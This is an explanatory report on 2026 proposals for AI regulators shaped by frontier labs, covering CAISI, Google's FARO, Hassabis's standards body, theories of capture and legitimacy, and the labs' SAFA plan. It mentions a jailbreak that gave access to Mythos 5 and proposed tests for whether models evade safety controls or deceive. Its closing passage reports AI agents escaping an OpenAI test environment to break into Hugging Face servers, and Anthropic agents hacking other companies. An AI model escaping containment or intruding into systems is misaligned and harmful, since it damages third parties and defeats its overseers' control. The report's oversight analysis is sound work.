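# AI regulators designed with frontier laboratories: the proposals, their models in finance, aviation and nuclear power, and the question of legitimacy

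## What a regulator is and what makes one legitimate

In 2026 the companies that build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, set out who they think should oversee them. The developers say that such models may become dangerous. OpenAI warned in *People must remain in control of the future* that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". The same companies hold most of what an outsider would need to check the danger. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) puts the private share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80 percent and observes that most researchers able to evaluate a frontier model work for the laboratories that build them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five developers, which differ widely.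 Google wants an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision, Anthropic wants a public agency that could block a release, and OpenAI wants a stronger version of an existing federal testing center. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint calls for licenses, while Meta rejects any review before release. There are also the laboratories' own standards body and the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact of September 2026.

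### The jobs of a regulator and the bodies that do them

Regulation covers several jobs: writing rules, testing products against them, licensing (giving permission in advance), investigating when something goes wrong, and punishing violations. One body can do all of this, but often several share the work. For example, the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, divides a small part of it among several agencies. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the White House science office, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the cybersecurity agency CISA and others had 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking, or measuring, how capable a model is. The National Security Agency, after consulting them, would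 then determine which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The scheme is voluntary, so developers decide whether to give the government early access to a covered model, and no agency licenses models. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, quotes the order's disclaimer that its frontier-model section authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

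The bodies that do these jobs differ mainly in where their power comes from. A statutory regulator is a public body created by legislation, which gives it legal powers to make or enforce rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is one example. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes how it runs its own crash tests, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards.

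A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, usually funded by its industry, that makes and enforces rules for its members. Without government supervision, its power depends on the members' agreement, and a company that dislikes a ruling can usually leave. Supervised self-regulation adds a public agency that must approve the private body's rules and can review or reverse its decisions. A statute may also require companies to be members to do business, so they can't leave and keep operating. FINRA, the financial self-regulator the plans copy, works this way.

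A standards body writes technical requirements but may have no power to enforce them. Its standards can gain legal force when a legislature writes them into law, a customer requires them in a contract, or a court treats them as the measure of reasonable care. A company that helps write a voluntary standard may therefore be helping to write a future legal duty for itself and its competitors.

The remaining terms concern who does the checking. In delegated certification, a public regulator lets a company's own staff certify compliance on the regulator's behalf, an arrangement best known from aircraft manufacturing. In plain self-certification, the company vouches for itself in its own name. In an audit, an outsider examines whether a company met a stated requirement. An audit can only be as demanding as that requirement, so an auditor who measures a company against its own written procedures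 may pass it even if those procedures are poor. A company can also do its own testing under rules set by a regulator. As Hatheway points out, drug makers run their own clinical trials, but under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration established.

### CAISI, the federal testing center

The United States has no federal statutory regulator for frontier models. The nearest equivalent is a small office inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI's proposal to build up the center uses the name CAISI.

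The center's present mandate comes from a press release, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It directs CAISI to help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI is also to assess foreign systems and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. After the center's latest change of name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats these duties nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Neither version gives the center the power to demand a model, compel a change or stop a release.

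The center has access to models by the developers' consent. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that every major American frontier laboratory was now taking part, but that the center still lacked permanent legal standing. Such wide participation is an achievement for an office that cannot require it, but because it is voluntary, a developer could withdraw when a test mattered most.

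In 2026, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. CAISI, the government's testing office, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence. Transformer adds that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. The government could therefore block a model without considering its own office's test results.

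The center's position weakened further during the year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, according to AP. The center is also short of money. AP reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer, which also counts a federal technology loan, estimates about $15 million for 2026 and says British funding is almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

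Control has also moved toward the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told AP that findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center prominence and funding.

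Less of the work is now public. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. AP's report that the center had ceased publishing research is slightly overstated. The center's web page carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-June, and by mid-November NIST was listing a new paper from the center on how developers should prepare for incidents in training and evaluation. The wider testing scheme is just as hard to inspect. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House declared the framework under the June order complete on August 3 without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a starting date.

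Congress could give the center a basis in law. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to do so, the latest action listed in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, the bill would in effect let CAISI continue its current work with more stability and a little more money. That would make the center harder to abolish, but its role would still be testing.

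### Capture

Much of the suspicion about a regulator that an industry helps to design concerns "capture", a word people often use for any influence they dislike. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, defines it more strictly as the process or result in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This can happen in the text of a regulation or in the way officials apply it. Neither a single concession nor a rule that suits both the industry and the public meets the definition.

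In an older and more sweeping account, now the classic one, the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit ("The Theory of Economic Regulation", 1971). He reasoned that an industry can use the state's coercive power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Politicians can provide these benefits in return for the votes and money they need. The industry tends to outbid the public because it has few members, each with much at stake, while a consumer loses a little on each purchase and has little reason to find out why.

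As evidence, Stigler compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s and found that states with many farm trucks allowed heavier loads. So did states where railroads carried freight over long distances and had less to fear from trucks. He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. But in 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines over the objections of most of the large carriers, which is difficult to explain if industries generally get the regulation they want. The theory still applies as a warning about motive, because a developer that asks for regulation may want safety but may also benefit if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

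Capture can also occur without a bargain of this kind. A regulator that depends on the industry for its information can end up deciding in the industry's favor because it has no other source of facts. "Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture" (2010), by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, describes a related problem in which companies flood an agency with so much technical material that public-interest groups drop out and only the industry is still taking part. With frontier models the more obvious problem is a shortage of information. CAISI sees the models that developers choose to submit, and private evaluators face the same constraint. Hatheway notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has early access at OpenAI and Anthropic and receives computing credits from laboratories it works with, while organizations without such ties often cannot get full access.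 This does not show that METR's findings are biased, but it does mean that the companies being examined control part of what the examiner needs.

A third route to capture is a shared outlook. In his chapter of the Carpenter and Moss volume, the legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture and named three mechanisms: regulators may identify with the people they regulate, defer to them because of their higher status, or belong to the same social networks. Officials captured this way sincerely believe they are serving the public. This makes cultural capture hard to prove, since an official who adopts the industry's view may simply have heard a good argument.

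This risk is hard to avoid in frontier AI because most of the people who understand the models learned by building them. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. Burns, who was director for four days, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the post. White House officials were still concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in an open dispute with the administration. A rule against hiring from the laboratories would have excluded both men and much of the expertise the center needs.

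Carpenter and Moss proposed a test for telling capture from ordinary influence. Anyone alleging capture must first state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could overturn. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Most accusations skip the last step, which is to show that the industry intended the shift and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

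CAISI is a fair case on which to try the test. On the present record, political control describes the case better than capture does. The end of regular publication looks like a loss to the public and may suit developers, but the evidence points first to the White House, and OpenAI had publicly asked for more money and support for the center. Transformer reports that business leaders took part in the struggle over Mythos, which is a reason to look further but does not show that companies caused the center's decline.

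Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak when industry influence makes regulation worse but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with the policy and the agency completely replaced. A weakly captured regulator is worth repairing, so evidence of industry influence is not by itself a reason to abolish a regulator.

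### Accountability and legitimacy

A regulator can be free of industry control and still answer to nobody. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007) as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a legislature, a court, an auditor or a professional body. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because someone must also be able to question the actor and act on the answers. A self-regulator whose board can dismiss its chief executive does meet it, but if companies fill the board, the regulator is accountable to those companies.

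Legitimacy is the broader question of why anyone should accept a body's authority. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for it in *Governing in Europe* (1999). Input legitimacy comes from authorization, when the people affected by the decisions chose the decision-makers or at least had a say in the choice. Output legitimacy comes from results, when the body solves the problem it exists to solve. Vivien Schmidt's "Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited" (2013) added the process between the two, which she called "throughput" and which can more plainly be called procedural legitimacy. It depends on whether a body works competently and openly, answers for its decisions, and listens to the people with a stake in them. Both works are about the European Union, whose institutions make binding rules at some distance from voters, so the scheme applies well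 to regulators.

The three grounds cannot always make up for one another. Schmidt argued that good results can make up for weak authorization, and strong participation for disappointing results. Fair procedure, however, earns a body little credit if its policies fail or nobody authorized it, while corruption or secrecy can discredit both its mandate and its results. This is awkward for industry-designed oversight, because the best argument for letting developers build their own regulator is that they know how to test the models and a government office of CAISI's size does not. That is a claim about results, and outsiders can judge it only if they can see the tests and trust how the body ran them.

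One can apply these ideas to a particular design by asking seven questions, whether the design comes from a legislature or from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

1. Who authorized it? A statute, an executive order and a contract among companies confer different kinds of authority. They also differ in how easily someone can revoke them.
2. Who writes the rules? Whoever sets the threshold for a frontier model decides which companies carry the burden, and this is where Stigler's worry about shutting out competitors applies most directly.
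3. Who pays? A fee that the law fixes gives a company less leverage than a contribution it can withhold. Public money creates dependence of its own, as CAISI's budget shows.
4. Who staffs it? The answer should cover where people worked before, what shares they still hold and where they may work next.
5. What can it stop? Its reach might extend to a training run, a release or a model already in use, or it might end at advice.
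6. Who can overrule it? An appeal to a court protects companies against arbitrary decisions. A quiet veto by a politician, or by a board that the companies control, can make the regulator's decisions meaningless.
7. What can the public see? Rules, test results, penalties and the reasons for decisions all count here. Without them an outsider cannot apply Carpenter and Moss's test, because a shift in policy that nobody can observe is a shift that nobody can trace to its cause.

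## Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision

Google's proposal comes in two documents that describe somewhat different bodies. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, a policy paper published on June 25, 2026, asks federal policymakers to consider a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which calls for a "Standards Body" much like FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokerage firms. In both proposals, the industry would pay and the federal government would supervise. But Hassabis describes a test that models would eventually have to pass before release, while Google's paper relies mainly on companies' own assurances and on outside audits.

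### Members, money and the board

Under Google's plan, a company becomes a member of the FARO by developing a frontier model. The initial threshold could be 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) used in training. Other regulations already use this number, and Mark Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts only a handful of models on the market above it. Google concedes that computing power is a poor measure of danger. It wants NIST or the FARO to move promptly to a standard based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Hassabis would classify models as "Frontier-class" solely by their scores on benchmarks that the body would choose and keep updating. Models below that line, including any from startups or universities, would be exempt.

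In both versions the body could end up deciding which companies it regulates. Its members would also vote on the rules, so established companies would have an interest in setting the criteria for coverage to suit themselves. Hassabis says the title of "Frontier Lab" would carry significant prestige, which is probably true and is another reason it matters who awards it. Thomas, who had proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI in April, would have the supervising agency decide which companies are regulated.

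Google expects the industry to fund the FARO and notes that the body could pay market salaries. Hassabis thinks the funding must be substantial, because the body would need first-rate engineers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Neither document explains how to set each company's share or what would happen if a company stopped paying. Thomas proposes a levy on firms that sell computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set in the statute. Those firms would pass the cost on to all their customers. The levy would weaken any single developer's influence over the budget, but it would work less well on Google, which is both a developer and one of the largest sellers of computing power.

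Google would put both independent directors and industry representatives on the board but does not give the ratio, which would determine which group could outvote the other. Hassabis mentions independent technical experts and open-source representatives but does not say whether the large laboratories would also have seats. Thomas wants independents to outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no firm has a seat of its own. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the sitting independents and a majority of the industry governors. Thomas intends this to produce governors the industry respects, but it would also let the industry block candidates it expected to be difficult.

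Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, among others, as the supervising agency, while Hassabis names none. Thomas says Energy has no regulatory culture, Treasury is far from the technology, and Commerce leans toward industry. He would still build the supervisor out of CAISI, the testing center inside Commerce, because it has the core expertise.

Google also lists many precedents, from FINRA to the organization that sets reliability rules for the electric grid. It describes them as private bodies that write and enforce binding rules, subject to a government agency's ultimate veto. The American Medical Association is on the list but doesn't fit this description, because doctors join it by choice and state boards control their licenses.

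### Self-certification, audits and tests

Under Google's plan, each company would write and publish its own framework, covering its risk thresholds and corresponding safeguards, its plan for critical incidents and its internal oversight. The framework would also explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the company would self-certify to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk. Most frontier laboratories already have such frameworks, as Google points out, so at first the self-certification would be the main change.

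An outside auditor hired by the company would check once a year whether the company had kept to its framework. Google calls this a "procedural" audit and would include protections for the company. Auditors would work from a predefined and limited set of documents, such as model cards (developers' summaries of a model's abilities and test results). The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. These protections are defensible, since the files hold trade secrets and a public list of security holes would help attackers. But the auditor might never examine the model itself, and the public would not learn the result.

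It is also unclear how binding the audits would be. In Google's announcement of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Kent Walker (2026) wrote of "independent, voluntary audits". In the paper, however, Google wants the FARO to have the power to enforce safety measures, and it expects that laboratories could later have to submit their models to "substantive" audits against technical standards. This requirement would wait until the FARO had adopted and validated such standards, and Google gives no date.

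Hassabis would have laboratories give the body a model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It could also check whether models that act on their own try to get around safety controls or show signs of deception. Google's paper has nothing like these last tests, because the frontier dangers it lists are things a person might do with a model's help. Hassabis is also worried about what a model might do by itself, which is why he also wants developers to keep a model's written reasoning readable, so that people can follow how it reached an answer.

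At first the body would consult the laboratories on the tests, so the companies would help write the tests for their own models. Hassabis recognizes that a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it safer, so he wants the body to develop its own tests that the laboratories have not seen. He also expects tests to go out of date quickly and suggests revising them perhaps every quarter.

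Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the procedure had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Hassabis thinks this requirement could follow quickly but does not say who would judge whether the procedure works. Thomas argues that compulsory membership and binding rules would require a statute. He suggests that until Congress passes one, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that follow the resulting standards.

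Under the essay's plan, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough, a power with no counterpart in Google's paper. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) gave this as much prominence as the screening of models. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination.

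Neither Google nor Hassabis explains what happens when a company disputes a result or ignores it. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals. In his version, the body would first try to settle a dispute. If that failed, it could issue a formal ruling, which the company could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines to the agency.

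### What the government did

In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that nobody at the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026).

Later that month Trump was due to sign an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their release. He called it off on May 21, and accounts of who persuaded him conflict. Politico reported that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had called him to warn that the order would slow innovation. The Washington Post and Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, which cites unnamed people, also credited Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk called the report false, and Meta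 said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision.

The order that Trump signed on June 2 cut the 90 days to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that some in the industry had wanted 14. The period resembles the one Hassabis later proposed, but the order covers only cyber capabilities, and its 30 days run before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Google would keep this scheme and add the FARO alongside it.

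On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the ban applied inside and outside the United States, and that a US official confirmed the letter ordering it. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models down for every customer.

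The reported trigger was a document that Amazon had shared with the administration. It described a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (Willison 2026 reproduces the notice). Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

A July 17 Bloomberg report, reprinted in Claims Journal (2026), said that OpenAI had trouble in the same weeks and made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to the report, which also disclosed that the administration was considering a standing regulator. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would create an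 independent body that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. An unnamed White House official would say only that the administration was considering several proposals.

By the same account, the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and technology companies tired of improvised decisions. Bloomberg could not say what tests the new body would run, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. As Thomas points out, Congress has also set up self-regulatory organizations under other federal agencies for futures trading, the electric grid and horse racing. Fortune (2026) therefore overstated the case when it explained the choice of the SEC by calling it the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers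 to such organizations and oversee them. The SEC does have the most experience, but in Thomas's view it lacks the technical knowledge and the security-clearance arrangements to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

In August the idea became a draft executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cited two people who had seen a draft, which called for a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models. Only unnamed sources have described why the order stalled, and their accounts differ in emphasis. Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in the week of August 17. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting, Trump placed the call, and Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan outright but argued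 that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach.

A September Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, attributed a larger role to the industry. Its sources said that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stalled the plan by speaking to Trump separately. The three worried about who would sit on the body and about the power it might concentrate in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk's opposition is a little surprising, because Bloomberg had listed him in July among those who praised Hassabis's proposal.

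Two options remained at the start of September, a FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's, according to Politico reporting cited in Constantin (2026), *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. By the middle of the month, the Journal's sources said that Trump had not agreed to set up the FINRA-style body. Constantin sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after the industry makes contact. The May order does not fit this pattern well, because the draft already ruled out mandatory licensing. The June text gave the government less time with the models than the May text had, but neither gave it the power to hold them back.

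### The case for the design

The most practical argument for industry funding is that people who understand frontier models are expensive to hire. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISI's reported budget of $10 million would pay for ten engineers and leave nothing for computers. A private body could pay market rates, and Google adds that the body's staff could hold the security clearances needed for classified work. The body could also learn about models from across the industry, whereas each company now knows mainly about its own.

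A private body may also be faster. The Washington Examiner essay *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), which favors the idea, argues that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. Thomas agrees that industry insiders can write rules faster and more expertly than an agency can, but he doubts that they would keep doing it, because an unsupervised body would serve its members best by writing one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stopping. He would therefore let the supervising agency demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. The private body's speed thus depends on supervision by a capable public agency, which the United States does not yet have.

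Developers also want to know in advance what the government will require. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales on two models in June, and by Thomas's account informal negotiation ended the restrictions. A published test with a fixed period and a right of appeal would be better for a company than informal negotiation, and probably better for the public, which could at least learn the standard. But Google's plan would not remove the Commerce Department's power over exports. Google says the FARO would add to the national-security programs, not replace them, so a developer could pass every test and still receive the same letter that Anthropic did.

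Thomas also makes a constitutional argument. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so a new public agency would follow the politics of whoever held office. A private board would be outside the president's direct control. That protection is only partial, because the agency above the board would still answer to the president and could refuse the board's rules. Such independence also draws criticism. A year earlier, the Washington Examiner, which ran the essay in favor, had published a case for abolishing self-regulatory organizations as opaque and unaccountable private bodies with powers that belong in government.

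Thomas admits that none of these advantages strictly requires a private body. Congress could let a public agency pay high salaries, charge the industry fees and skip the usual waiting periods for rules. He answers that Congress has never given a direct regulator all of those features, but has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organizations. That is a reasonable basis for predicting what Congress will do, but it does not show that a private body is better.

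### Objections to the money, the aims and the reach

Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism and media at the University of Alabama, gives the fullest critique of Google's paper in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026). He points out that the companies would help to fund the FARO, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. He does not think this guarantees failure, but he would not assume that the body is independent unless it met certain conditions. These are a public-interest majority on the board, legally required and independently administered funding, public summaries of audit findings, and limits on moving between the regulator and the companies. Google's paper meets none of these conditions, and its provision for confidential audit reports contradicts the one on public summaries.

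Vice President JD Vance has also voiced suspicion of the companies' motives. In September he told reporters that AI companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse". Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk reportedly raised a version of an old worry, that leading firms use rules against their rivals. All three run companies with something to lose from such a body, which is a reason to check their claim but does not make it wrong. Google's published design leaves room for leading firms to use the body this way, because it sets no ratio for the board and lets the body itself decide where to draw the line for membership.

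Gondwe also objects to speed as one of the FARO's aims. Google wants the FARO's board to balance safety against innovation and "speed to market in a global race". He argues that a regulator should be able to delay a system when the evidence is incomplete, and that caution starts to look like a threat to the country if speed is a national priority. Every regulator has to consider the harm delay can do, but Google's plan makes speed part of the board's purpose and gives seats to people whose companies profit from it. Congress could easily fix this by making safety the body's purpose and requiring it to justify delays.

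Gondwe's main complaint is that the FARO would not cover the everyday harms of widely used AI. Google proposes the new institution only for the national-security risks of frontier models. For chatbots and automated decisions, it would mostly rely on existing law, with amendments. Gondwe answers that existing law depends on identifying a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, while many harms from AI build up without any of these being clear. He gives the example of a local newsroom that loses visitors and advertising because search engines and chatbots summarize its reporting, although nobody has plainly copied an article. In a workplace, software may rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals, and each decision looks small.

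Google's paper asks for new federal rules on children's use of chatbots and on marking AI-generated content, so it does not leave everyday harms to existing law alone. It also links to an article in Lawfare that would confine the self-regulator to catastrophic risks and exclude job losses and copyright. There is a good argument for that narrow remit, because a body with one job is easier to staff and to judge. But Gondwe's point still holds in part, because the money, the experts and the access to models would all go to the dangers that developers and security agencies already worry about.

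If the rule made American companies wait 30 days but not Chinese ones, it would drive customers away from the United States without making anyone safer. Bloomberg's July report came just as the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivaled more expensive American ones, and Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" over government approval. Hassabis says the framework could apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed, but he does not explain how.

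Thomas would not let Chinese firms join the body, because members would vote on American rules and take part in sensitive tests for which foreign nationals cannot get clearances. The law would instead apply to the American companies that offer Chinese models. Cloud companies and resellers could offer access to a closed model, which stays on its developer's servers, only if the body had certified the American version. Open-weight models are harder to regulate, because anyone can download and alter them. Thomas would have the supervising agency keep a register of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests, and a company deploying one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. He admits that this would not stop a determined individual, but he thinks it would cover most business use, which makes up most of the volume and much of the risk. But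 someone planning an attack is not a typical business customer, so the scheme would be weakest against the attacks that are the reason for having it.

Google eventually hopes for reciprocity, in which other countries automatically accept models that the FARO has verified. This would spare developers repeated tests and help governments with few specialists. Gondwe points out that these governments would be adopting an American standard shaped partly by American companies. The standard might barely address failures in local languages or dependence on foreign cloud services. He wants these governments to help write the standards and remain free to make their own assessments.

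### The Council on Foreign Relations conditions

The most constructive response was *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by the policy specialists Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published it on July 23, while the White House was still reviewing the Treasury plan. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The paper accepts a FINRA-like body under the SEC as a reasonable choice and argues that its success depends on details nobody had yet settled.

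Their first condition would change Google's design the most. They want to separate the jobs of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing tools, and running the tests, with separate funding for each. AI companies would not fund the work on definitions. They compare evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Industry could instead pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public service would run the tests, for example the research organization RAND together with a civil-rights nonprofit such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. They do not say where the neutral money for the definitions would come from, and CAISI's budget suggests that Congress may not provide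 much.

Nguyen and colleagues also want agreements that commit a company to provide both funding and access for several years, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. Companies now let evaluators in at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements and one release at a time. The agreements would also cover unreleased systems that a company uses internally. Hassabis's review begins up to 30 days before release, so it would miss a model that a laboratory kept for its own use.

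The regulator would need rules on secrecy before it has anything to keep secret. Its early access to every frontier model would make it a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. The paper proposes a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence community that would advise on the tests without writing them. Results would come in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the laboratory, and classified details of what a model can do. According to the paper, officials tend to classify more and more without such limits. The public ratings would also answer part of Gondwe's complaint about confidential audits.

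They want evaluation to become a profession, with scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that a job at the regulator is not just a step toward a job at a laboratory. They also ask for honesty about how little the tests can yet prove. Benchmarks become less informative over time, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a model can change after it passes. For now, they argue, a regulator should certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day. Google's procedural audits are closer to this advice than Hassabis's pass-or-fail test is. But Google would audit a company only once a year, against rules the company wrote for itself, which is much less than continuous monitoring.

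Finally, they would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organizations, and protect funding for assessments of effects on privacy and other rights. Officials in Brussels or Tokyo have little reason to accept the verdict of an American body funded by American companies, and the authors doubt that the public would trust a regulator that ignored its worries about jobs, privacy and inequality. Likewise, they write that industry can fund and staff most of what is missing but cannot supply its own neutral convener. They would have a small coalition draft the blueprint with the companies and the government. It would include a defense research institution, a civil-society group and specialists in measurement.

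## The laboratories' own standards body and the White House Accord

When the White House did not adopt a supervised regulator, three of the laboratories that wanted one, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, began planning a private body. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). On September 29, 2026, they and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge to install safety controls and have outsiders check them. Participation in both SAFA and the accord is voluntary.

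### How the plan lost its supervisor

Events over the summer had made common rules harder to put off. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models, and ran code on dozens of servers. The agents ran on an unreleased model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

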